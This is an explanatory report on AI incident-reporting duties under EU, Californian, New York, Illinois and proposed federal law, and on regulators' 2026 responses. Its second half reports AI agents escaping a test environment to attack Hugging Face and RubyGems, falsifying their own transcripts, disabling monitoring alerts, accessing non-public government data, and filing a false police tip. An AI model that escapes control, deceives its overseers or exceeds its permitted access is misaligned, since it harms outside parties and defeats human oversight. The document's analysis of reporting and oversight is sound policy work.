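# Cooperation between AI developers and regulators under disclosure duties and enforcement

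## What AI developers must tell regulators

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Until 2025, these companies largely decided for themselves what to tell governments about the risks of their models and what had gone wrong with them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents to a public authority, and large developers can be fined if they don't. The reporting duty took effect in August 2025 in the European Union and in January 2026 in California, and it takes effect in January 2027 in New York and Illinois.

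Regulators want these reports because almost everything they would need to know about a frontier model is inside the company that built it. Outsiders can see a bridge collapse or a factory leak, but when a model evades its developer's monitoring during internal use, months before release, the only traces may be in the developer's own logs. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, attributes a similar concern to the European Commission, which holds that the early signs of an incident are scattered and short-lived, and that the provider has often lost or overwritten them by the time it notices the incident. The opening findings of the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, acknowledge that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but add that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.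 Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the statute as a way to gather evidence first, so that later regulation can be based on it.

A regulator in this position has to give companies a reason to report problems. It can fine companies that stay silent or be lenient with those that report. These approaches may conflict, because a company that expects to be punished for whatever it reveals has some reason not to look very hard for problems. Aviation, environmental law and other older safety regimes have combined the two in several ways, and four terms from those regimes recur throughout the debate about AI.

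A **disclosure duty** is a legal obligation, backed by a penalty, to give safety information to a regulator or the public. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. **Voluntary reporting** means giving a regulator or a shared body information that no law requires. SB 53 also encourages developers to report incidents with models below the statute's size threshold, but attaches no consequence if they don't. A **self-audit** is a firm's own systematic search for breaches or hazards, as when a refinery checks its emission logs against its permits before an inspector arrives. A **safe harbour** is a rule that shields a firm or person from some or all penalties on stated conditions. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it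 within 21 days and corrects it.

The same information can fall under different headings. If a developer discovers during a self-audit that a copy of a model was stolen, the law may require the company to report the theft, allow it to stay silent, or reward it for reporting. This depends on how each statute defines a reportable incident, and the definitions differ considerably.

### The European Union

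Article 55(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference for laboratory staff published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, puts the threshold for the safety requirements at 10^25 computing operations in training. A company that has trained a model with that much computation and deployed it in the EU must meet these requirements unless the AI Office grants it a waiver.

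Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 sets no number of days. For those a developer has to turn to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the voluntary code by which providers can show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it accept four deadlines for a first report:

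- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

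Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity, but the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code thereby adopts the reading that a serious breach is reportable in itself, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Its glossary also extends exfiltration beyond ordinary theft to include the model itself transferring weights out of secure storage.

The reporting deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's *involvement*, which may be well after it hears about the harm. A signatory must report even if it only suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". Under the Code, signatories also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report problems.

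The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and a description of the material that shows the model's involvement. It must also set out the signatory's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. While the incident remains unresolved, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving it, the signatory sends a final report, which adds a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risk. The date of the final report therefore depends largely on how quickly the signatory takes these measures.

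A near miss does not trigger a report on its own. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The reporting rules mention near misses only at the end of the list of what goes in a report, as an example of the patterns a company should mention if it has reason to connect them with a serious incident that did happen.

The voluntary code does not bind a company that has not signed it. Meta declined to sign, and Kodama and Chen explain that a non-signatory still has the duty in Article 55 and must show another adequate means of meeting it. According to Commission guidelines they quote, such a company may receive more requests for information because the AI Office will understand less of what it is doing. A signatory that files a report on day six after a breach has missed the code's deadline, but whether it has also broken the Act presumably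 depends on what "undue delay" means. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents with high-risk AI systems, which fall under a separate article of the Act, does not settle that question, since it leaves aside reports under Article 55.

Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The fine can apply to a breach of the reporting duty or to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

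It is less clear what happens to a company that reports promptly but turns out to have been at fault. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The firm compares this with data-breach notices under the EU's privacy law, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but it reasonably doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The principle is also much weaker than a safe harbour, because a company can still be fined without having admitted anything.

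### California

SB 53 covers fewer models and a narrower set of events than the AI Act. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times Kodama and Chen's European figure. Every frontier developer must report incidents. A "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

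Much hangs on the term "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report, is then any of the following:

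1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

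The first three items on California's list require that harm has already occurred. Only the fourth covers events in which nobody is hurt, and its two qualifications leave the developer room for judgement. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and, so far as anyone knows, does nothing with them. A signatory of the EU Code has five days to report the theft, but a developer in California has no duty to report it until it leads to an injury or a catastrophe. An autonomous cyberattack that costs its victims $20 million also seems to fall outside the Californian list, because the loss is far below the billion-dollar threshold.

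SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second, slightly wider definition of the same term, under which a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not widen what the company must report.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be Cal OES. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to include a root cause analysis or follow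 up, though it "may" file an amended report if it learns more later.

Unlike the EU Code's incident rules, SB 53 requires regular reports even when nothing has gone wrong. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. A company may use a powerful model for its own research for some time before releasing it, and a law that applied only from release would miss that period. Two features weaken the rule. The developer can switch to "another reasonable schedule" just by telling Cal OES in writing, and the statute does not say how thorough an assessment must be. The only pressure to be thorough is indirect, since the company's published framework must describe how it assesses and manages internal-use risk, and breaking that framework is a violation.

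Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs developers, and members of the public who want to report an incident, to a confidential online portal. California exempts submissions from both groups from its public records law, but Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The public will see only an annual report with anonymised totals. The state's list of agency filings, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives January 1, 2027 as the date of the first one.

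California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, scaled to severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies when a company fails to report, fails to publish or send a required document, breaches its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. For a company with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of revenue, compared with 3 percent in Europe.

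SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up that trains a very big model on investors' money and has little revenue must report an incident, but faces no penalty under the statute if it doesn't. SB 53 also has no safe harbour for incident reports. No clause reduces the penalty for a prompt report, and none stops the Attorney General from using a report as evidence of another violation.

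### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois adopted California's thresholds and its four categories of critical safety incident almost word for word. The three states' laws differ in timing, in who receives the disclosures, and in penalties.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office; national authorities where applicable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
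| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if risk to life is imminent | Cal OES; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same four categories | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if risk to life is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
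| Illinois SB 315 | Same four categories | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if risk to life is imminent | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and Attorney General; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 with a memorandum that criticised its lack of specificity. She had agreed changes with the legislature, and on March 27, 2026 she signed amendments that bring the act close to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals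 the article enacted in 2025 and replaces it with a new one, so descriptions of the act written before March 27, 2026 may be out of date.

The 72-hour limit is the obvious difference from California's law, but when the period starts may matter as much. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, and a company could argue that it discovers one only when its internal investigation is over. In New York, the period can start from a formal determination or from the moment the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. Under the New York and Illinois laws, a company can't safely delay the deadline by delaying its conclusions. Early reports will sometimes lack detail or be wrong, but both states let a developer file an amended report later.

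New York also closes one of the gaps in California's law by requiring a large developer to get the office's agreement if it wants a different schedule for its summaries of internal-use risk. It keeps the gap in the penalty clause, which still names only large frontier developers. New York dropped California's invitation to voluntarily report incidents with smaller models, while Illinois kept it.

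Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each incident report goes to both the Attorney General and the emergency agency. The Attorney General, who can sue developers, therefore receives reports directly, whereas California's Attorney General sees them if Cal OES passes them on. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary of the signed law, lists the same four required items for a report as California's law. The penalty figures in the table come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, which also gives January 1, 2027 as the start of the incident-reporting duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives a later date, January 1, 2028, for the safety frameworks.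 From then on, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California's statute nor New York's requires.

### The federal position

In the United States, the binding duties specific to frontier AI are in state laws. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published on October 22, 2026, John Bailey counted three states with enacted legislation: California, New York and Illinois. The corresponding federal duty is still a proposal, in the *FRONTIER Act*, Representative Jay Obernolte's July 2026 House bill.

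The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that one had occurred, and to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if the risk to life was imminent. It uses the same four categories of incident as the state laws but removes the condition of death or bodily injury from two of them, so developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. If a thief copied the weights and did nothing with them, the developer would have to report the theft to the federal government but not to California, New York or Illinois. Removing the condition is probably the bill's largest practical change, because it would make developers report many near misses that they don't have to report under the state laws.

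The bill's maximum penalty is again $1 million per violation, but each day that a violation continues counts separately, so a report filed 30 days late could bring a fine of up to $30 million. The penalties apply to every frontier developer, including small companies. A developer is "large" if, over the preceding three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded laboratory with few customers would qualify, though its revenue would be too low to meet California's test. Like the state laws, the bill would require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, in this case to Commerce. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and to sue over violations.

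A federal reporting duty would not necessarily double developers' paperwork. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both allow the state agency to designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that declares that it will follow the designated rule, and does so, satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty. Under the New York State Senate's version of the RAISE Act, it must still send the state a copy of each report at the same time. A developer that makes this declaration but fails to meet the federal standard would violate state law.

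Developers share all other information specifically about the safety of frontier models with the US government under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models for testing before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by arrangement with their developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, mainly with one another. In September 2026 leading developers also signed a voluntary White House accord. A company could withdraw from any of these arrangements without breaking a reporting law. The testing agreements let governments see what a model can do before anything has gone wrong, which the statutes mostly do not, but only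 as long as the developer remains willing.

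## What developers reported in 2026 and how regulators responded

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days and injured nobody.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its agents had carried it out, as Arnold and Llerena recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). It is doubtful whether any law required OpenAI to tell a regulator, although people expect incident-reporting laws to cover roughly this sort of event, in which a developer loses control of its own systems and an uninvolved company is harmed. Only the EU's and California's reporting duties were in force at the time. New York and Illinois use California's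 definition, so their laws would have left the same doubts.

### The breach under the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act lists the harms that make an incident serious, and the breach does not clearly fit any of them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by LawAI, a research organisation that specialises in AI law, finds that only the clause on serious harm to property could plausibly apply. Nobody died or suffered harm to their health, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record points to a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. But "property" in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none, so on the wording alone OpenAI probably had nothing to report.

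The definition fits poorly because legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they added rules for general-purpose models, which are components of such systems, and reused the definition without adapting it. Its list of mostly physical harms suits a faulty medical device better than a model that can break into other people's computers.

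The European Commission has tried to fix this through interpretation. Its guidelines treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, has similar wording. There is therefore a good argument that OpenAI had to report, though a company that did not want to report could still contest that argument on several points.

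It could argue, for instance, that a breach is "related to the model" only when the model is the target, as when someone steals its weights. But the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, which makes sense only if a model can carry out a breach itself. Signatories to the Code are also expected to report when their model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to a serious cybersecurity breach. LawAI concludes that the wording arguably covers an attack by a model, which seems the better reading.

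A company could also dispute that the breach was serious, since neither document defines the word. LawAI bases its assessment of seriousness on what the agents did. About 1,200 of them got around the barriers separating them, some 700 went on to join the attack, and some falsified the transcripts of their own activity. These facts are better evidence of how badly OpenAI's controls failed than of how much damage Hugging Face suffered, and a developer might argue that seriousness depends on the damage.

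The most difficult question is whether the Act covered the models. It generally applies to models on the EU market, but the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents built on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, so whether the Act covered Sol at the relevant time is also debatable.

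LawAI reports that some legal authors think this matters little, because a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development. It also argues that once Sol's involvement triggered the duty, OpenAI had to report on the internal model too, because a report that left out the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires.

If the internal model had acted alone, the argument for a duty would have been much weaker, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same. The duty is therefore least certain for unreleased models, which are often a developer's most capable ones. These models may also run with fewer safeguards, as in this evaluation, for which OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking.

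The guidelines and the Code don't bind courts. But only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer that ignores the Commission's interpretation takes a risk. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, but that doesn't show whether the company thought the Act required it to. The report therefore can't be clearly classed as either compliance with a disclosure duty or voluntary reporting.

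### The breach under SB 53

Three of California's four categories of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or very large-scale damage, so they don't cover the breach. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Arnold and Llerena test the breach against each of the fourth category's conditions.

The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. They could also have been using every available means to solve their task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified transcripts that LawAI mentions have since strengthened the case for deception.

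SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill on set tasks and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, its design did not account for an attack on a real company. The exclusion therefore probably does not apply.

The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena find the hardest condition to satisfy. The breach caused far less harm than the casualties or damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The condition arguably concerns risk rather than actual harm, so hundreds of agents attacking a company without instructions could be some evidence about a danger that the statute names, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. However, most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and the statute provides no test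 for which increases are material. LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge this with confidence.

The internal model may also not have been a frontier model in the legal sense. According to LawAI, no public data confirm whether OpenAI trained it with enough computation to meet the definition.

Arnold and Llerena object that, under these conditions, SB 53 requires a report only after the developer has determined whether a model deceived it and whether the model has become more dangerous, even though a regulator wants the report partly to learn those things.

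Even a clear duty to report would have produced little information. In July, outside experts wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape from, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it. A developer can file the brief report that SB 53 requires without answering any of these questions, but the EU Code's root cause analysis should cover at least some of them.

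LawAI would replace California's conditions with observable events. A developer would have to report whenever a model circumvented its controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, even if no harm resulted. The Hugging Face breach would qualify immediately. California's government has moved in the same direction. A September executive order called for a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach, and a panel's November report proposed a 48-hour deadline, as Jefferson Public Radio reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

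Because California keeps individual reports confidential, the public has no direct way to check whether OpenAI filed one with Cal OES.

### Incidents that came to light later

OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside service before the Hugging Face breach. In May 2026, they flooded RubyGems, a public package registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI writes that OpenAI "apparently" did not report this incident to the AI Office.

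The legal arguments for reporting the two incidents are similar because both times OpenAI's agents attacked an outside service that many developers use. But the differences may have mattered to OpenAI, which could have treated the RubyGems incident as a near miss if none of the packages stole credentials. The Code does not require a signatory to report a near miss on its own. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the scope of the duty at least partly explains the silence.

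In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data on an Australian government health statistics portal. The press covered the incident on September 23. LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it informed the AI Office.

A gap of three months does not by itself show that a company missed a legal deadline, because the deadlines in the EU Code and SB 53 start only when the developer learns what its model has done. A developer that monitors its agents poorly learns of incidents later, so its deadlines also start later. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days afterwards.

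The Code partly counters this by requiring signatories to search outside sources for incidents. SB 53 has no such rule. LawAI recommends that California add a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that developers do not benefit from failing to look for incidents.

OpenAI has told the California Attorney General's Office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Rob Bonta, the Attorney General, has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the figure counts the company's own reports of lost control, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach. Many of the 80 may fall outside every legal definition of a reportable incident, so a developer may know of many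 failures that statutory incident reports would never reveal.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profit organisations brought against five AI developers in November, alleges two incidents involving Anthropic's models. In the first, a model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, which an ABC News headline of October 12 linked to an unsolved murder. In the second, Claude got past a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote-count data. The plaintiffs are private parties and rely on press reports for these allegations.

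Neither incident looks reportable under the frontier AI laws. A false tip could harm an innocent person, but it would not count under the first three of California's categories unless it led to an injury. California's deception category covers only deception aimed at the developer. The false tip is not a cybersecurity breach either. Getting past a paywall might be one, but it would be hard to call it serious.

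The two incidents are too few to show whether Anthropic is more or less candid than OpenAI, but they suggest that unreported incidents are not limited to one company. The plaintiffs allege a much larger problem, citing reports that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control.

Where the law does not require a report, regulators depend on what a developer chooses to share. OpenAI has published a framework indicating that it is willing to share information voluntarily, and it has called for common global standards for incident reporting. LawAI welcomes this openness but does not think regulators can rely on it. Other developers may be less willing, and a company can change its mind when competition or internal priorities give it reason to withhold information. LawAI would therefore like the EU to reward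 developers that report, perhaps with a safe harbour.

### The European Union's first requests for information

The AI Office could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU, describes its approach until then as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He saw this period first-hand, but only from the companies' side. He says developers could use the time to work out whether the rules applied to their models, draft the documents, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply.

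The first formal requests for information went out within a month of the change. Mätzler dates them to August 24, while an article on Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, gives August 29. The earlier date is more likely because August 29 was a Saturday and Mätzler quotes the document's title, which suggests that he or his colleagues handled it.

That title, "Simple request for information", may be misleading. For some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, but it can be fined if it gives a misleading answer. Under the stricter rules for general-purpose models, a developer that ignores a request faces the same maximum fine as one that gives a false answer.

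Some of the requests concerned safety and security. The AI Office asked how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, how they arrange independent external evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their obligations under Article 55, which include reporting serious incidents. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

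The AI Office sent separate requests on copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. These companies had not published the required summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal compliance talks with the office. The requests required them to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

The choice of these companies is some evidence, though limited, that informal cooperation affects how the AI Office treats a developer. The companies had also failed to publish a document that the Act requires, and the AI Office might have written to them for that reason alone. Cooperation also does not seem to exempt a developer from formal questions. The requests on safety went to leading developers, and the Commission had promised companies that follow the Code only "increased trust".

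If a developer's answers to a request for information are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models. These companies have a legal right to complain that a model's developer has broken the Act. If they and the developers' employees use these channels, the AI Office will depend less on developers to report their own failures.

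### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

American authorities had no comparable supervisory relationship with developers, and after the breach they used their general investigative powers. The Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide investigation, but Myrow (2026) warns in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that such investigations can take years. Fifteen other states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records about the breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the coalition sought transparency and accountability.

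California went furthest. At the end of September, the state attorney general's office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had demanded information from the company as part of a formal investigation. OpenAI said it looked forward to working with the office and would provide information about the incident and its response. On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

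Bonta alleges in the suit that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, and that the testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute. Neither of the suit's two claims is for failing to report an incident under SB 53.

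The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which include violations of other laws. Some of the alleged facts would fit, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies, and SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its published safety framework.

The civil penalties may be small. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court might instead count violations another way, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices and change how it operates, which could affect the company much more than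 the penalties.

The state relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint's introduction cites more than 80 losses of control, a figure from OpenAI's statement to the Attorney General's Office. The state also treats OpenAI's account that it learned of the breach from Hugging Face as evidence of "alarming gaps" in its monitoring. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites two of the company's publications from the autumn. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

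Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. The state cites this alleged withholding as evidence that OpenAI obstructed the investigation, while also using what the company did disclose as evidence that its testing was unsafe.

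OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the Attorney General's Office several times, published detailed technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company had called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Bonta rejects that description because he considers the attack an entirely foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment.

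No court has ruled on any of this. The lawsuit might still bring out more information than SB 53 would have. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, expects that discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account from the public.

### Whether enforcement changed what developers disclosed

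The dates don't support very well either the claim that developers disclosed more after regulators became stricter in 2026 or the claim that they disclosed less.

OpenAI knew of its agents' role in the breach by July 21 at the latest. If it met the Code's five-day deadline, it told the AI Office by July 26, a week before the Commission could fine anyone. The threat of an immediate fine cannot explain a report by then. OpenAI may have wanted a good relationship with a regulator that was about to gain new powers, but publicity is at least as plausible a reason, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and OpenAI had little to gain by hiding from the AI Office what it was telling the public.

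The RubyGems incident supports the same conclusion. LawAI discusses it together with the Australian breach, which the press covered in late September. By then, the Commission had been able to impose fines for weeks, but OpenAI had apparently still not reported the RubyGems incident to the AI Office. This doesn't show that the power to fine is useless, because fines can only encourage reports that the law requires, and OpenAI may have believed that the law did not require this one.

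More incidents became public after July, but that could have happened without any pressure from regulators. OpenAI reviewed its models' activity more broadly after the breach, which would tend to uncover more incidents. Journalists and affected organisations were also paying more attention.

OpenAI published unflattering findings during California's investigation. The October report on disabled monitoring came after the subpoena, and the research on supervision came a month later. If Bonta's account is right, however, the company was withholding details from his office during the same period. Both can be true because a company chooses what to put in its reports and how to present it, while a subpoena may force it to hand over documents it would never have chosen to release. The number of reports a developer publishes would therefore be a poor measure of its cooperation with regulators.

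The lawsuit changes the incentives from November onwards, because developers have seen a state use a company's own admissions against it. In July, before any of these cases, Arnold and Llerena predicted that as long as reporting remained almost entirely voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The non-profit organisations' suit gives this some support. It names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants, but the four examples of other incidents in its opening paragraph all involve OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three companies may have had fewer incidents, or they may have disclosed fewer.

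A developer that reacted to this by saying less would also be taking a risk, because Bonta's complaint treats withholding information as a wrong in itself. So a cautious company might respond to the suit by answering regulators' questions more fully while publishing less, or by writing down less about its own failures in the first place.

Nobody can yet tell which of these will happen, and the official figures will not help much at first. California's first annual summary of incident reports will have no earlier year for comparison. A low total could mean that developers had few incidents, had incidents that fell outside the definition, or did not report the ones they had.

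## The case for protecting developers who report

When an AI agent escapes from a test, the engineers who ran the test know things that outsiders can't reconstruct, such as which setting was wrong, who noticed it and why nobody fixed it. Supporters of protection believe a company will share these details only if nobody uses the report to punish it. They also think the details are worth more than a fine, because a full description may keep other companies from making the same mistake, while a fine penalises one company after the event.

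On this view, a penalty for not reporting can make a company file a report but can't easily make the report informative. SB 53 asks for "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and a company worried about a lawsuit can write one in two sentences. Fear of liability may also discourage testing. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

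Kolt and colleagues list four reasons developers may be reluctant to report: legal liability, the loss of commercial secrets to competitors, damage to their reputation, and the risk of exposing themselves while competitors stay quiet. A safe harbour addresses only the first. For the others, they suggest giving details of how a model was built only to governments, removing developers' names before other companies see a report, and sharing safety information only with developers that contribute some. Developers could also pay a deposit that they get back gradually if they take part in good faith. Several members of the group worked at Google DeepMind, which would be among the companies reporting.

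### Who proposes what

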